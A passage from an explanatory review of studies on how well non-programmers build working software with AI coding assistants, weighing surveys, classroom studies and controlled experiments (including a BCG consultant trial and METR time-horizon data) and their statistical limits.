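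The older tools might well do better on this task, because their ready-made connectors would probably make the Google script unnecessary. The study can't show whether they do, because both of its groups used AI.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes an experiment in which Peng and colleagues divided 95 developers into a group with an AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, and a group without one. Among those who finished, the developers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The comparison with the second group is what shows that 71 minutes was fast. Even with 95 people, the estimate of the time saved was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

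A fair test would randomly assign non-programmers to an AI assistant or a low-code platform, give them the same form to build, and have someone else check the results. It would need far more than 33 people. If the true success rates were 75% and 60%, a standard calculation gives about 150 people per tool for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that AI coding matches low-code platforms is harder still, because a small study can miss a real difference. The researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a match, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

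Much of the case for AI over the visual platforms rests on what the tools can do. Pattnayak and Bohra argue that prompts can now replace complex logic that once required hand-written code, and that many people find prompting easier than learning a visual interface. They also note that similar prompts can produce different results, which makes testing harder. These are reasonable predictions, but no one in their review built the same application with both prompts and a visual platform to compare them.

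*LLM4FaaS* (2025), which presents a system for turning plain descriptions into cloud applications, mentions two closer comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared developers' discussions on the forum Stack Overflow and concluded that the AI-based approach suits a wider range of problems. Another team added a language model to a low-code platform and found it much faster than modelling by hand. But forum discussions don't measure success, and the second study compared low-code platforms with and without AI.

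The wider literature on vibe coding doesn't fill the gap. Siddeeq and colleagues classified 144 sources by audience and found that 78% addressed novices or non-programmers and 53% addressed experts. They stress that these figures describe the sources' audiences and don't compare the groups. They also consider the evidence on different kinds of task too thin to say where vibe coding works better.

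### What a study this small does well

Showing that something is possible takes much less evidence than showing how often it happens. If even two or three of the students who knew no HTML were right that their forms worked, then some people who can't write a web page can get one built by describing it. Almost none of the biases above threatens that conclusion. Missing students, friendly answers and generous self-grading can inflate the success rate, but the true number of successes would be zero only if every report were wrong. Help from a partner remains a complication, more for the master's students than for the bachelor's students.

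Weber argues that self-assessment and a single coder are acceptable in a first exploratory study. This is therefore a sound defence of claims about feasibility, and most of Weber's wording is limited to such claims, saying that the approach "could be" viable and that the topic is "promising". A footnote adds that AI-written code may contain errors and security holes and needs careful testing. The defence doesn't cover claims about replacing low-code platforms, which need a comparison with those platforms even in an early study.

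Small studies are also good at finding common obstacles. If a problem affects a share s of people, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 33 participants, a problem that affects one person in ten will turn up about 97% of the time, and one that affects one in 20 about 82% of the time. Counting each pair as a single case reduces the sample to 23 and these figures to about 91% and 69%. With a 20-minute introduction and a short questionnaire, Weber learned that the connection to the spreadsheet needs attention first. The interval around 15 of 33 is wide, from about 30% to 62%, but a course designer would fix the problem whether it affected 30% of people or 62%.

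By the same formula, a fault that affects one form in 100, such as a script that exposes every respondent's answers, has only about a 28% chance of occurring even once among 33 people, so a group this size will usually miss it.

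## Surveys of people who already build software with AI

One class of 33 engineering students is too small a sample for precise estimates. The easiest way to find a larger and more varied sample is to recruit people who already build software with AI. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 of them in early 2026, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals, and compared their motives, their experiences, their opinions of the code and how they checked it. They didn't ask whether particular applications worked, so there is no success rate to compare with Weber's. They did ask what people do when the code fails, and compared the reactions of people without training with those of professionals.

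### Recruitment and data checks

Fawzy and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first asked members about their programming background and whether they had ever vibe coded. The resulting pool of 665 people included 299 non-developers, 228 novices and 138 professionals. Of the 665, 386 said they had vibe coded. The researchers invited 260 of those 386 and got 181 responses.

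They calculated beforehand that they needed 159 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. "Medium" means that the group averages vary about a quarter as much as the individuals within a group. A sample of 162 would detect a small difference, where the averages vary a tenth as much as the individuals, only about one time in five.

They then removed 13 incomplete questionnaires and six that people had finished in under four minutes, their estimate of the least time an attentive person needs (the median was 9.8 minutes). They found nobody who had ticked the same answer throughout. Raising the cut-off to five minutes left 157 people and the same pattern of results. These checks catch careless answers, but not answers from people who sincerely overestimate how thoroughly they test.

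Of the 54 non-developers, about 65% used vibe coding for hobby or creative purposes, and only 15 (28%) used it for work. About half had made small scripts, and just under a third had made web or mobile applications. Most used ChatGPT, and only one used Cursor. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about office staff building tools for a department.

### Where the groups agreed and where they differed

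Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median rating for some of them, in shortened wording.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything often just works | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| I usually reprompt several times | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I sometimes abandon a task when the output gets too messy | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | No |
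| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 | No |
| I could not have built this software otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The groups showed no clear difference in their answers to any of the six statements about the experience of vibe coding or the six about code quality. Group membership accounted for at most 2% of the variation in the ranked answers. Small differences could still exist, but a large one is unlikely. For example, non-developers were about as likely as professionals to say that they needed several prompts to get something usable. This is the survey's closest measure of effort, and it suggests that repeated prompting is normal for everyone.

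The groups differed most on whether they could have built their software without AI. Non-developers agreed most strongly that they could not have, and group membership accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers. Non-developers also gave the model less context, such as data or example files, and had less back-and-forth with it than professionals did.

About 45% of the 54 professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between roughly 32% and 58%. The most common answer among novices was "often", and only non-developers answered "never".

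Other answers don't fit this well. All three groups tended to disagree that they run code without checking it first and to agree that they test or review it carefully. The wording doesn't specify what counts as a check, so a non-developer who clicks every button and a professional who reads every line can both truthfully claim to be careful.

### The perception-action gap

Fawzy and colleagues mainly interpret their results as a "perception-action gap", in which people at every level of experience know that AI-generated code can be faulty, but the ability to find and fix the faults still depends on experience. They call vibe coding partly democratising because it spreads the ability to produce software more widely than the ability to evaluate it.

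The answers about giving up on debugging support this best. A non-developer who agrees both that the code is fragile and that they give up on debugging because they can't understand it is describing the gap fairly directly.

The evidence on perception is thinner. The statements were general, and anyone who has read a few articles about AI mistakes can agree that the code is "often fragile or error-prone" without being able to point to a fault. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that shared exposure to such talk may explain why the groups answered alike. The groups also showed no detectable difference on five of the seven statements about checking and debugging. Reprompting may also be a sensible strategy, since a model can often fix a bug faster than a person can. Fawzy and colleagues present the gap between perception and action as a hypothesis for researchers who can observe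 behaviour, which seems right.

They also tried to find out which aspects of experience matter. They used regression to estimate how each of four factors was linked to reprompting, giving up on debugging, and how often people check, while holding the other factors constant. The factors were the respondent's group, weekly hours of vibe coding, how long ago they took it up, and weekly hours of coding without it. The results are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that a higher answer becomes more likely. An interval that includes 1 means that the data are compatible with no link.

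| Factor | Reprompts instead of debugging | Gives up on debugging | Checks code more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rather than non-developer | 1.01 (0.61 to 1.68) | 0.76 (0.46 to 1.26) | 1.40 (0.83 to 2.34) |
| Longer use of vibe coding | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.99) | 0.89 (0.76 to 1.03) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| More coding without vibe coding | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97) | 0.92 (0.81 to 1.04) | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.31) |

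Once the model includes the usage factors, the group no longer predicts any of the three outcomes at the usual threshold. The factor that predicts checking is hours spent coding without AI, grouped into six bands. Each step up a band multiplies the odds of a higher answer by 1.15, so moving from the lowest band to the highest would roughly double them. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that accumulated practice drives the differences and that the label a person chooses adds nothing.

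That fits the result for reprompting, where the professionals' odds ratio falls to almost exactly 1, but it fits the other two less well. For checking, the professionals' odds ratio is still 1.40 and the interval extends above 2, so the group may well matter even though 162 people were too few to show it. For giving up on debugging, which is the clearest sign of the gap, no factor in the model reached the threshold, so the regression doesn't explain the result.

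The direction of cause is also uncertain. Writing code by hand may teach people to check, but careful people may be more likely to learn to code. A little ordinary programming might help people with no training, but it would take a trial to confirm this.

### Self-rated experience is unstable

All of these comparisons depend on respondents classifying themselves correctly. Of the 96 people Fawzy and colleagues could match, about a quarter had switched groups within four weeks, nearly all of them into or out of the novice group. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 36%.

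The definitions probably caused some of these changes. A person can count as a novice for having done small personal projects "involving programming or AI coding tools", so an untrained person who built a recipe organiser at home with ChatGPT fits both of the lower groups. Some of the changes may also be real, since a person can finish a programming tutorial in four weeks.

Of the 54 people in the non-developer group, 25 (46%) said they never code without vibe coding, so the other 29 apparently code at least a little without it.

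Putting people in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are. The differences that Fawzy and colleagues found are therefore probably somewhat larger in reality, and there may be real differences where they found none. Comparisons with the novices are affected most. The problem is probably at least as large in Weber's study, where students rated themselves only once and without definitions.

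### Two courses in which students directed coding agents

Course surveys draw on a known class, so readers can at least work out how many students did not respond. Martin and Schwander (2026), in *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education*, surveyed business AI students at a Swiss university of applied sciences. Five respondents called themselves beginners and seven said they had basic programming knowledge, so they were similar to Fawzy's novices. Each had spent a semester building business software with coding agents, specifying requirements and writing tests before the agent wrote the code.

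Martin and Schwander avoided some weaknesses of the Kempten study by sending an anonymous link after they had graded the module and including reversed statements to detect people who agree with everything. However, of the 34 students invited, only 23 opened the questionnaire and 13 completed it. Twelve of the 13 said they would use the process again, but the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 35% to 97%, depending on what the other 21 students thought.

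All 13 respondents said they had made faster progress with the process, and most were confident that their code was correct, based on passing tests and trying out the software. The statement that they could follow the agent's code at any time was among the lowest rated in the survey.

Students answered differently when they wrote freely than when they responded to ready-made statements. Six agreed with a statement that they had adopted suggestions without really understanding them, but 11 of the 13 described doing this when asked about a situation in their own words. They blamed tiredness, time pressure and features beyond their skills. Seven agreed that they reviewed changes through pull requests, a formal step in which someone looks over new code before it is added to the project, but only one mentioned this when writing freely. Ready-made statements seem to understate embarrassing habits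 and overstate good ones. Fawzy and colleagues relied mostly on such statements, so their figures for careful checking may be too high.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied more advanced students at a Brazilian university. Pairs had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with agents. Of the 33 students who answered the survey, 82% were in their seventh or eighth semester and 64% had already worked in software development, so the results don't directly describe non-programmers.

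Only 36% of these students believed they could assess whether the generated code was correct, though 61% believed they could write instructions that lead an agent to the result they want, and 58% believed they could notice when it strayed. They had read a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 55% said they could not modify it without the agent. People with no training would presumably find it even harder to assess and modify the code.

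Pinto and colleagues also compared the survey answers with the project histories, where students had to declare which agent, if any, had produced each change. Among the 15 respondents whose own changes carried such declarations, the share of the code they credited to themselves was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with the share of changes they declared making at least partly by hand. Eleven of them had never declared any work by hand, yet they credited themselves with a median of 20% of the code. Some may have forgotten to fill in the declaration, but either way the students' own accounts don't reliably show who wrote the code.

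In a larger survey, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from scientists who program, each describing one recent task. Just over half described running the code to see whether it worked, and about 3% mentioned automated tests. Their methods of checking hardly varied with years of programming experience. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fawzy and colleagues' finding that professionals check more often, because O'Brien and colleagues asked how people had checked on one occasion, and nearly all of their respondents could already program (their median experience was six years).

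Scientists with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves for the task they described, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably linked to the methods they reported using.

### People who tried and stopped

A survey of current users leaves out most of the people for whom vibe coding didn't work. Suppose that 100 non-programmers try it and 50 get a working application. If 40 of those who succeeded and 10 of those who failed carry on, a survey of the remaining 50 users will find that 80% succeeded on their first attempt, when the true rate was 50%. Surveying more users would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

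Fawzy and colleagues screened for experience of vibe coding, so their respondents may include a few people who had stopped. The paper doesn't say how many, and most of the statements describe a current habit ("I usually reprompt"). The limitations they list are self-report, unstable categories and the kind of people who join Prolific, but not the lack of people who had quit.

This gap could explain one of their main results, that non-developers and professionals gave similar ratings. A professional who gets bad code can repair it and carry on, while a non-developer with the same code may get stuck and quit. The non-developers who remain would then be those with unusually good luck, easy projects or a lot of patience, and their experiences would resemble those of professionals. The similar ratings are therefore weak evidence that beginners in general have as good an experience as professionals.

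*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program, surveyed in the summer of 2025. About a quarter had either never tried AI coding tools or had tried them and given up. The rest rated how much the tools helped their productivity, at an average of 3.9 out of 5. O'Brien and colleagues think the average is high partly because only users answered this part, and people who saw no benefit were less likely to have adopted a tool.

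They asked the other group for their reasons and sorted 210 answers, some of which gave several. Forty-five mentioned wanting to keep or build their own skills, 45 had ethical objections, 42 had no need for the tools, 41 saw no time savings, and 40 complained of inaccurate results. One respondent had "wasted hours" on generated code that called a function that did not exist. Quitting therefore doesn't always mean failure, and people who left for ethical reasons may have been able to build things. But a survey of satisfied users would miss the complaints about time and accuracy. These scientists had a median of seven years of programming experience. Non-programmers who hit the same bug have fewer ways to get past it, so more of them may give up.

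Selection is even stronger in some vendors' surveys. According to the method published by the news site KRDO, the automation company Zapier's survey included only US workers who had already built or deployed a working tool with AI, so all of them had succeeded at least once. The Russian software firm Bitrix24 surveyed people who already used AI to write programs. Only 19% of them were developers, and 29% rated their starting level as zero, according to Российская газета's *Российские предприниматели начали писать софт без программистов* (2026). The users evidently include many beginners, but neither survey counts the beginners who gave up.

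Studies can avoid sampling only the people who succeeded by enrolling participants before they start and following all of them, including those who quit. *Vibe coding with preservice teachers* does this in part. It measured trainee teachers' confidence in programming at the start of a four-week course and again afterwards. Most of the trainees had little programming experience, and they joined as a class rather than as existing users, so the sample was not limited to people who had already succeeded. However, the study had no control group, so any change could also come from the instructor or from taking the same questionnaire twice.

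Pinto and colleagues surveyed the 36 students who handed in the assignment, and 33 of them (92%) answered. The other 12 of the course's 48 students handed in nothing and never received the questionnaire.

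## Experiments in which researchers checked the work

In an experiment, researchers can enrol people before they start work and test the finished programs themselves. They have done this with undergraduates who had never programmed, students who had taken a computer science course, and management consultants, about 30% of whom had never written code. The participants all used models that are now far behind the best ones, so the success rates need more cautious interpretation than the study designs.

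### Undergraduates who had never programmed

Feldman and Anderson (2024) studied 67 undergraduates at Oberlin and Wellesley, two small American colleges, in late 2023 for *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*. They defined non-programmers much more strictly than Weber did. They excluded anyone who had taken a course with weekly programming tasks, even in statistics, done a programming internship, or belonged to a group such as a robotics club. They allowed a week of programming exercises in a middle-school maths class.

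Each student got four small tasks typical of a first programming course. The screen showed examples of inputs with the correct outputs, but no description of the task, because students in earlier research had often pasted such descriptions straight into the model. The student had to work out the rule and describe it in English. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turned the description into a short Python function, and the platform ran it on the examples and showed which ones failed. Students could try again as often as they liked or move on. Codex had no memory of earlier attempts, so students had to submit a complete description each time, not just a correction.

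The students solved 1.4 of the four tasks on average. Feldman and Anderson compared them with 120 students who had finished one programming course and had done tasks from the same set in an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues.

| | No programming experience | After one course |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of four | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Prompts submitted per task | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Reliability of all prompts | 0.088 | 0.26 |
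| Reliability of prompts that had succeeded | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Lack of effort doesn't explain why the non-programmers did worse. One submitted 90 prompts and solved two tasks, and another tried 42 times without solving any.

The course may not explain the whole gap, since students who choose a programming course probably differ from those who avoid one. Feldman and Anderson's students rated their anxiety about maths at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for American high-school graduates in another study. The non-programmers also worked in a classroom after a longer tutorial, while the students in the earlier study worked remotely.

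### Prompt reliability

A language model can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so a student who solves a task may just have been lucky. Feldman and Anderson therefore ran every prompt 20 more times and counted how often the code passed all the tests. A prompt that worked in five of the 20 runs has a reliability of 0.25.

On average, the non-programmers' prompts produced a correct program in 8.8% of reruns. Even the prompts that had succeeded during the session worked less than half the time when rerun. Three students solved all four tasks, but their prompts worked in only 3% to 15% of reruns, and Feldman and Anderson attributed the students' success to luck.

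Retrying made up for much of this low success rate. If every prompt had an 8.8% chance of working, a student who submitted three or four per task would solve roughly 28% of the tasks. The students actually solved 35%.

Feldman and Anderson reran the prompts on StarCoder, a free open-source model, because it was cheaper than Codex and the earlier study had also used it. Some prompts may have worked less well on StarCoder than on Codex, so the absolute figures are uncertain. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because both groups' prompts were run on StarCoder.

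Low reliability also matters less to someone building an application than it may seem, because they can keep using code that works without generating it again. But they have to write a new prompt for every change, and reliability is a good measure of how clearly people can describe what they want.

### What went wrong with the wording

When asked about their problems, 28 of the 67 students mentioned the wording of their prompts, and 22 had trouble putting the task into words. Several expected synonyms to work. For example, "group" and "set" mean much the same in everyday English, but a set in Python is a specific kind of data. One student thought the model should have understood "flip" and "mirror" as requests to change the order.

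The non-programmers knew when a test had failed but not why, and many ran out of ideas. They rarely mentioned the generated code. In the earlier study, about a quarter of the students looked at the code before the test results, and some of them used it to improve their prompts.

Many participants thought they lacked the right technical vocabulary, but they may have been wrong. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an analysis of beginners' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, which found that success depended mostly on how much information a prompt contained. Replacing vague terms with precise ones made little difference unless the original word changed the meaning, such as "print" instead of "return". Students stuck in a cycle of failures often reworded their prompts without adding information, which rarely helped. Someone on a 40th prompt probably needs to add new information about the task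 rather than find a better word.

Sometimes the model failed even when the prompt was clear enough. In one task, each line of data contained a flavour, a type of dessert and a number, separated by tabs, and the function had to add up the numbers. Eleven students submitted 63 prompts, and none worked. Feldman and Anderson judged that 29 of them, such as a request to add the values at the end of each line, contained enough information for a person to understand.

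The same 11 students did very well on another task, counting the "&" symbols in a list of short strings. Ten of them solved it at the first attempt, and their prompts had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for the students who had taken a course. This was the only one of the 24 tasks on which the non-programmers' prompts were more reliable. Most of the non-programmers just asked the model to count the symbols, while the students with some training often tried to specify how the data was structured and got it wrong. The comparison rests on only 12 prompts from the non-programmers, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that stating the goal plainly works well when the goal fully specifies the task.

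### Web applications built without seeing the code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues recruited 100 students from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich who spoke English well. All had completed an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming, so they don't count as non-programmers. But their scores on a 12-question computer science test ranged from 8% to 100%, with an average of 53%.

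To get realistic tasks, the researchers asked eight experts to propose some and rate each other's ideas. This produced a scheduling application for courses and exams and a meal planner, and the researchers added a toy application whose labels gave no hint of its purpose. The students explored a sample application and then had to reproduce it or add features to it by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. As in Feldman and Anderson's study, they had no written specification to copy. The platform showed them which features of the sample they hadn't tried yet, and in 297 of the 300 submissions the student had tried them all, so low scores rarely came from overlooking a feature.

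One researcher graded every application without knowing whose it was, rating each core feature as "not acceptable", "below expectations", "meets expectations" or "exceeds expectations" according to a rubric written in advance. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the scores averaged 0.45. Individual students' scores ranged from 0 to 0.83, and the averages for the three tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.55.

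The average of 0.45 reflects how well the applications met expectations, not the share that worked. If the four ratings are evenly spaced, an application that met expectations on every feature would score 0.67, so the typical application fell between below expectations and meeting them. Time limits lowered the scores, since several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution.

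### Which skills predicted a better application

The students also wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a lay reader and took a test of general reasoning. The researchers had registered their main questions and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. The table gives the correlations with the application score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

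| Measure | Correlation | After controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 (compatible with zero) |
| Reasoning test | 0.35 | |

Among students with similar scores on the reasoning test, computer science knowledge still predicts a better application. For writing skills, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The paper's title names writing skills as a predictor, but that holds only if reasoning is left out of the analysis.

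The control is also imperfect because the reasoning test had only 16 questions and its consistency was below the usual standard. Controlling for a noisy test score removes only part of the influence of reasoning, so reasoning ability may still explain some of the remaining 0.28.

These relationships are modest. The computer science test and the essay together account for 21% of the differences in application scores. Among students with equal essay scores, those who did one standard deviation better on the computer science test (24 points out of 100) scored about 0.07 higher on the application scale.

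Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science knowledge could help students who never see the code because courses teach people to break problems into parts, and that knowing the vocabulary may help too. They also had an expert grade each student's prompts without seeing the results. These grades correlated with application scores at 0.48, more strongly than any of the tests did. In their analysis, better prompts accounted for about half of the link between essay writing and application scores. But the expert graded each student's whole sequence of prompts, including attempts at repair. A student whose application keeps breaking may write worse prompts as a result, so the influence could run in both directions.

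Writing skill mattered about as much for the toy application (a correlation of 0.24) as for adding features to a familiar kind of application (0.25). The researchers had expected it to matter most for the toy application, because the model couldn't guess what that application was for. Students who were frequent users of language models did worse (a correlation of −0.26), although the researchers had expected them to do better. These students also wrote weaker essays, so perhaps poor writers rely on AI more, or relying on AI weakens writing. Either way, frequent chatbot use isn't evidence that someone will build good software with chatbots.

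None of this shows that taking a computer science course makes people better at vibe coding, and Thorgeirsson and colleagues call for a controlled study to test this. Every participant in Zurich had taken such a course, so the results also don't show how far below 0.45 a complete beginner would have scored.

### Consultants doing a data scientist's work

In spring 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers from Boston University and OpenAI ran an experiment on BCG consultants. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) describes it in full, and *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) summarises it for managers. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 consultants to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 or to work without it. Of these, 573 began and 487 finished.

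This design separates the tool's effect from people's ability, which the experiments with students couldn't do. Both groups got 15 to 20 minutes of training. The ChatGPT group was trained in prompting, and the control group in using Google and programming websites. Each consultant then had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three.

For the coding task, consultants received two messy data files about customers, orders and products. They had to write Python code that split combined columns, removed missing, junk and duplicate entries, joined the files, and identified the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period. The instructions explained how to clean the data, so the main difficulty was writing code that worked. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted it in.

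As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI (the paper's counts imply that 31 of them did the coding task). The researchers divided the coding task into ten steps, weighted them by difficulty and compared each consultant's score with the data scientists' average. The table gives the scores as a share of that average, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Coding experience, self-rated | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
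|---|---|---|
| Never coded | 29% | 84% |
| Knew the basics | 36% | 78% |
| Competent | 44% | 95% |

People who had never coded gained 55 points with ChatGPT. Many consultants without it got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields. The dip among those who knew the basics is probably due to chance.

Across all levels of experience, the ChatGPT group reached 86% of the benchmark. Wiles and colleagues write that the group did "just as well" as the data scientists, because the difference was not statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from about 30 points below the data scientists to 2 points above, which is too wide to show that the two groups were equal. The data scientists also worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how consultants would compare with experts who use the same tool.

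The researchers originally registered a stricter measure, whether the consultant named the right five customers, and later switched to the share of steps. Only five of the 167 people with ChatGPT named the right customers, and none of the 133 without it did. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for this difference, so the effect of ChatGPT on the planned measure is not clearly distinguishable from chance. Wiles and colleagues explain the switch openly, and counting steps is a reasonable way to measure partial progress in 90 minutes. But 97% of the people with ChatGPT would have given a manager the wrong list of customers.

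The consultants with ChatGPT were furthest behind the data scientists on missing values and duplicates, by about 20 points. On joining and filtering the files, they were only about 8 points behind. A duplicate left in the data doesn't stop the program or produce an error message, so the code still prints five customers even though one of them is wrong.

The gains also depended on the task. In another task, consultants had to build a model that predicted football results, with no single correct method. People who had never coded gained only about 9 points from ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be chance, while competent coders gained 27. Sack and colleagues think that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither group tested its explanation.

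Sack and colleagues point out that even consultants who had never coded regularly clean data in tools such as Excel, so they had a good idea of what a correct result should look like. Someone without that background would probably have done worse.

### Skill without the tool

After the tasks, the researchers asked everyone five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning and told them not to use ChatGPT. The people who had used ChatGPT did no better overall than those who hadn't. About 35% of each group correctly answered the question about filtering rows in Python. Having done the coding task made no difference to how people did on that question either.

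Wiles and colleagues therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is worn. Their test was short, and the consultants had spent at most 90 minutes on each task and didn't know they would be tested. People who build tools for months might well learn more. Still, the result is a warning to firms that expect staff to learn programming by building software with AI.

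BCG advises companies on adopting AI, several of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant for BCG during the experiment. Random assignment and the registered plan protect the comparison between the groups fairly well against bias, but they give less protection against bias in choosing the headline number. The text of the report for managers gives the 86% and doesn't mention the five correct answers.

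### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The success rates of 35% in 2023, 84% in 2024 and later 45% with a better model can't be read as a trend, for the reasons shown in the table.

| | Undergraduates | Zurich students | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4 |
| Task | Short functions | Small web applications | Cleaning and joining data |
| Help | Automatic tests of each attempt | Sample to explore, live preview | Lesson in prompting, cleaning guidelines |
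| Score | Share of tasks passing every test | Average rating of features | Share of steps, relative to experts |

Results can depend heavily on how the work is scored. With the same code, the consultants reached 86% of the benchmark when the researchers counted steps and 3% when they counted correct answers. The undergraduates solved 35% of their tasks but had a reliability of 9% per prompt. Thorgeirsson and colleagues' figure of 45% would probably have been much lower if they had counted only applications in which every feature met expectations.

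The studies differed just as much in the help they gave participants. Feldman and Anderson's platform told students whether their code was correct, which is one of the hardest things for a non-programmer to find out outside a study. But it did not let them have an ordinary conversation with the assistant, in which a user can say "the total is wrong, fix it". The students in Zurich could compare their application with a working sample, which someone building a new tool would not have.

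For the same reasons, Weber's result, in which 24 of 33 students reported a working form, can't be compared with any of these figures. Weber's students had a better model than the undergraduates and hours instead of minutes, often worked with a partner, and judged for themselves whether their form worked.

Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the task, model and scoring stay the same. ChatGPT helped consultants who had never coded get much further with a data-cleaning task. In the Zurich study, people who knew more computer science tended to build better web applications. Feldman and Anderson's comparison is weaker because the students with training came from an earlier study, though both studies used the same model, tasks and scoring.

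### How far newer models date the results

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026, had one of 14.5 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled about every four months on METR's original chart. METR has since updated the chart, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are still getting better quickly.

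The coding task took BCG's data scientists well over an hour. GPT-4 was far from able to do it alone, so the consultants' contribution mattered a great deal. Current models can do the task easily, and a consultant who pasted the same instructions and files into one of them would probably get the right five customers without knowing any Python.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. That shift is small compared with the increase of about 200 times in the horizon between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

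A 50% success rate is also low for a tool that someone relies on at work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only about one hour. These figures come mostly from tasks that a computer can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Models also lag on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. A booking tool needs a small judgement of this kind when two clients want the same slot, and a user who never thinks of the case won't ask for it.

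Success rates on the same tasks would be higher today. Current models would almost certainly have understood the 29 adequate prompts about desserts that Codex failed on. The other 34 prompts lacked information that even a better model could get only by guessing correctly or asking. Users can now also avoid some of these problems by pasting in the examples or a screenshot of the application they want to copy.

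It is harder to predict how stronger models will affect the gap between people with and without training. If a model can do the whole task alone, everyone gets close to full marks and the correlation between skill and scores shrinks towards zero. But people may then attempt bigger projects, where planning and clear description could matter as much as before. The experiments can't settle this, because each used one model and a fixed set of tasks. The finding that consultants learned little while ChatGPT did the coding seems least likely to change, since a stronger model gives its user even less reason to understand the code.

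Research also appears after newer models have overtaken the ones it describes. Thorgeirsson and colleagues presented their study in April 2026, 11 months after the release of the model they used. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows nearly sevenfold in 11 months. *VibeJam* (August 2026) describes a platform for studying how people build websites with agents. One of its two user studies used GPT-4.1, from spring 2025. The five participants in that study were computer science students who had coded with AI before. They found it easy to review the code and test their sites, but the agent struggled with complex requests with several steps.

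In the other user study, 13 students built 22 websites, which were better than the ones agents made alone. That comparison will matter more as models improve, because if an agent working alone does as well as a non-programmer using it, we learn almost nothing about the person from a high success rate. Wiles and colleagues designed their tasks so that GPT-4 would fail alone, but they didn't include a group in which GPT-4 worked alone. Researchers still don't seem to have run experiments that check the work of people who have never programmed using today's agents, and those experiments will need an agent-only group.

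## How well people judge their own success

Researchers who check people's finished work can also ask them to rate how well they did. Comparing these ratings with the results shows how far to trust surveys such as Weber's, which recorded only self-ratings.

People's ratings of their own work can rank it correctly but still be too high or too low overall. Suppose ten people each build a survey form and rate it out of 10, and a tester then scores the forms on the same scale. If the people with worse forms gave lower ratings, but the average rating is 8 and the average score is 4, the ranking is right and the ratings are too high. A firm could use these ratings to find which employees need help, but not to find how many of its employees' tools work.

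Few researchers have recorded both how well people thought they did when using AI to write code and how well they actually did, and most of their participants could already program.

### Whether weaker performers rate themselves lower

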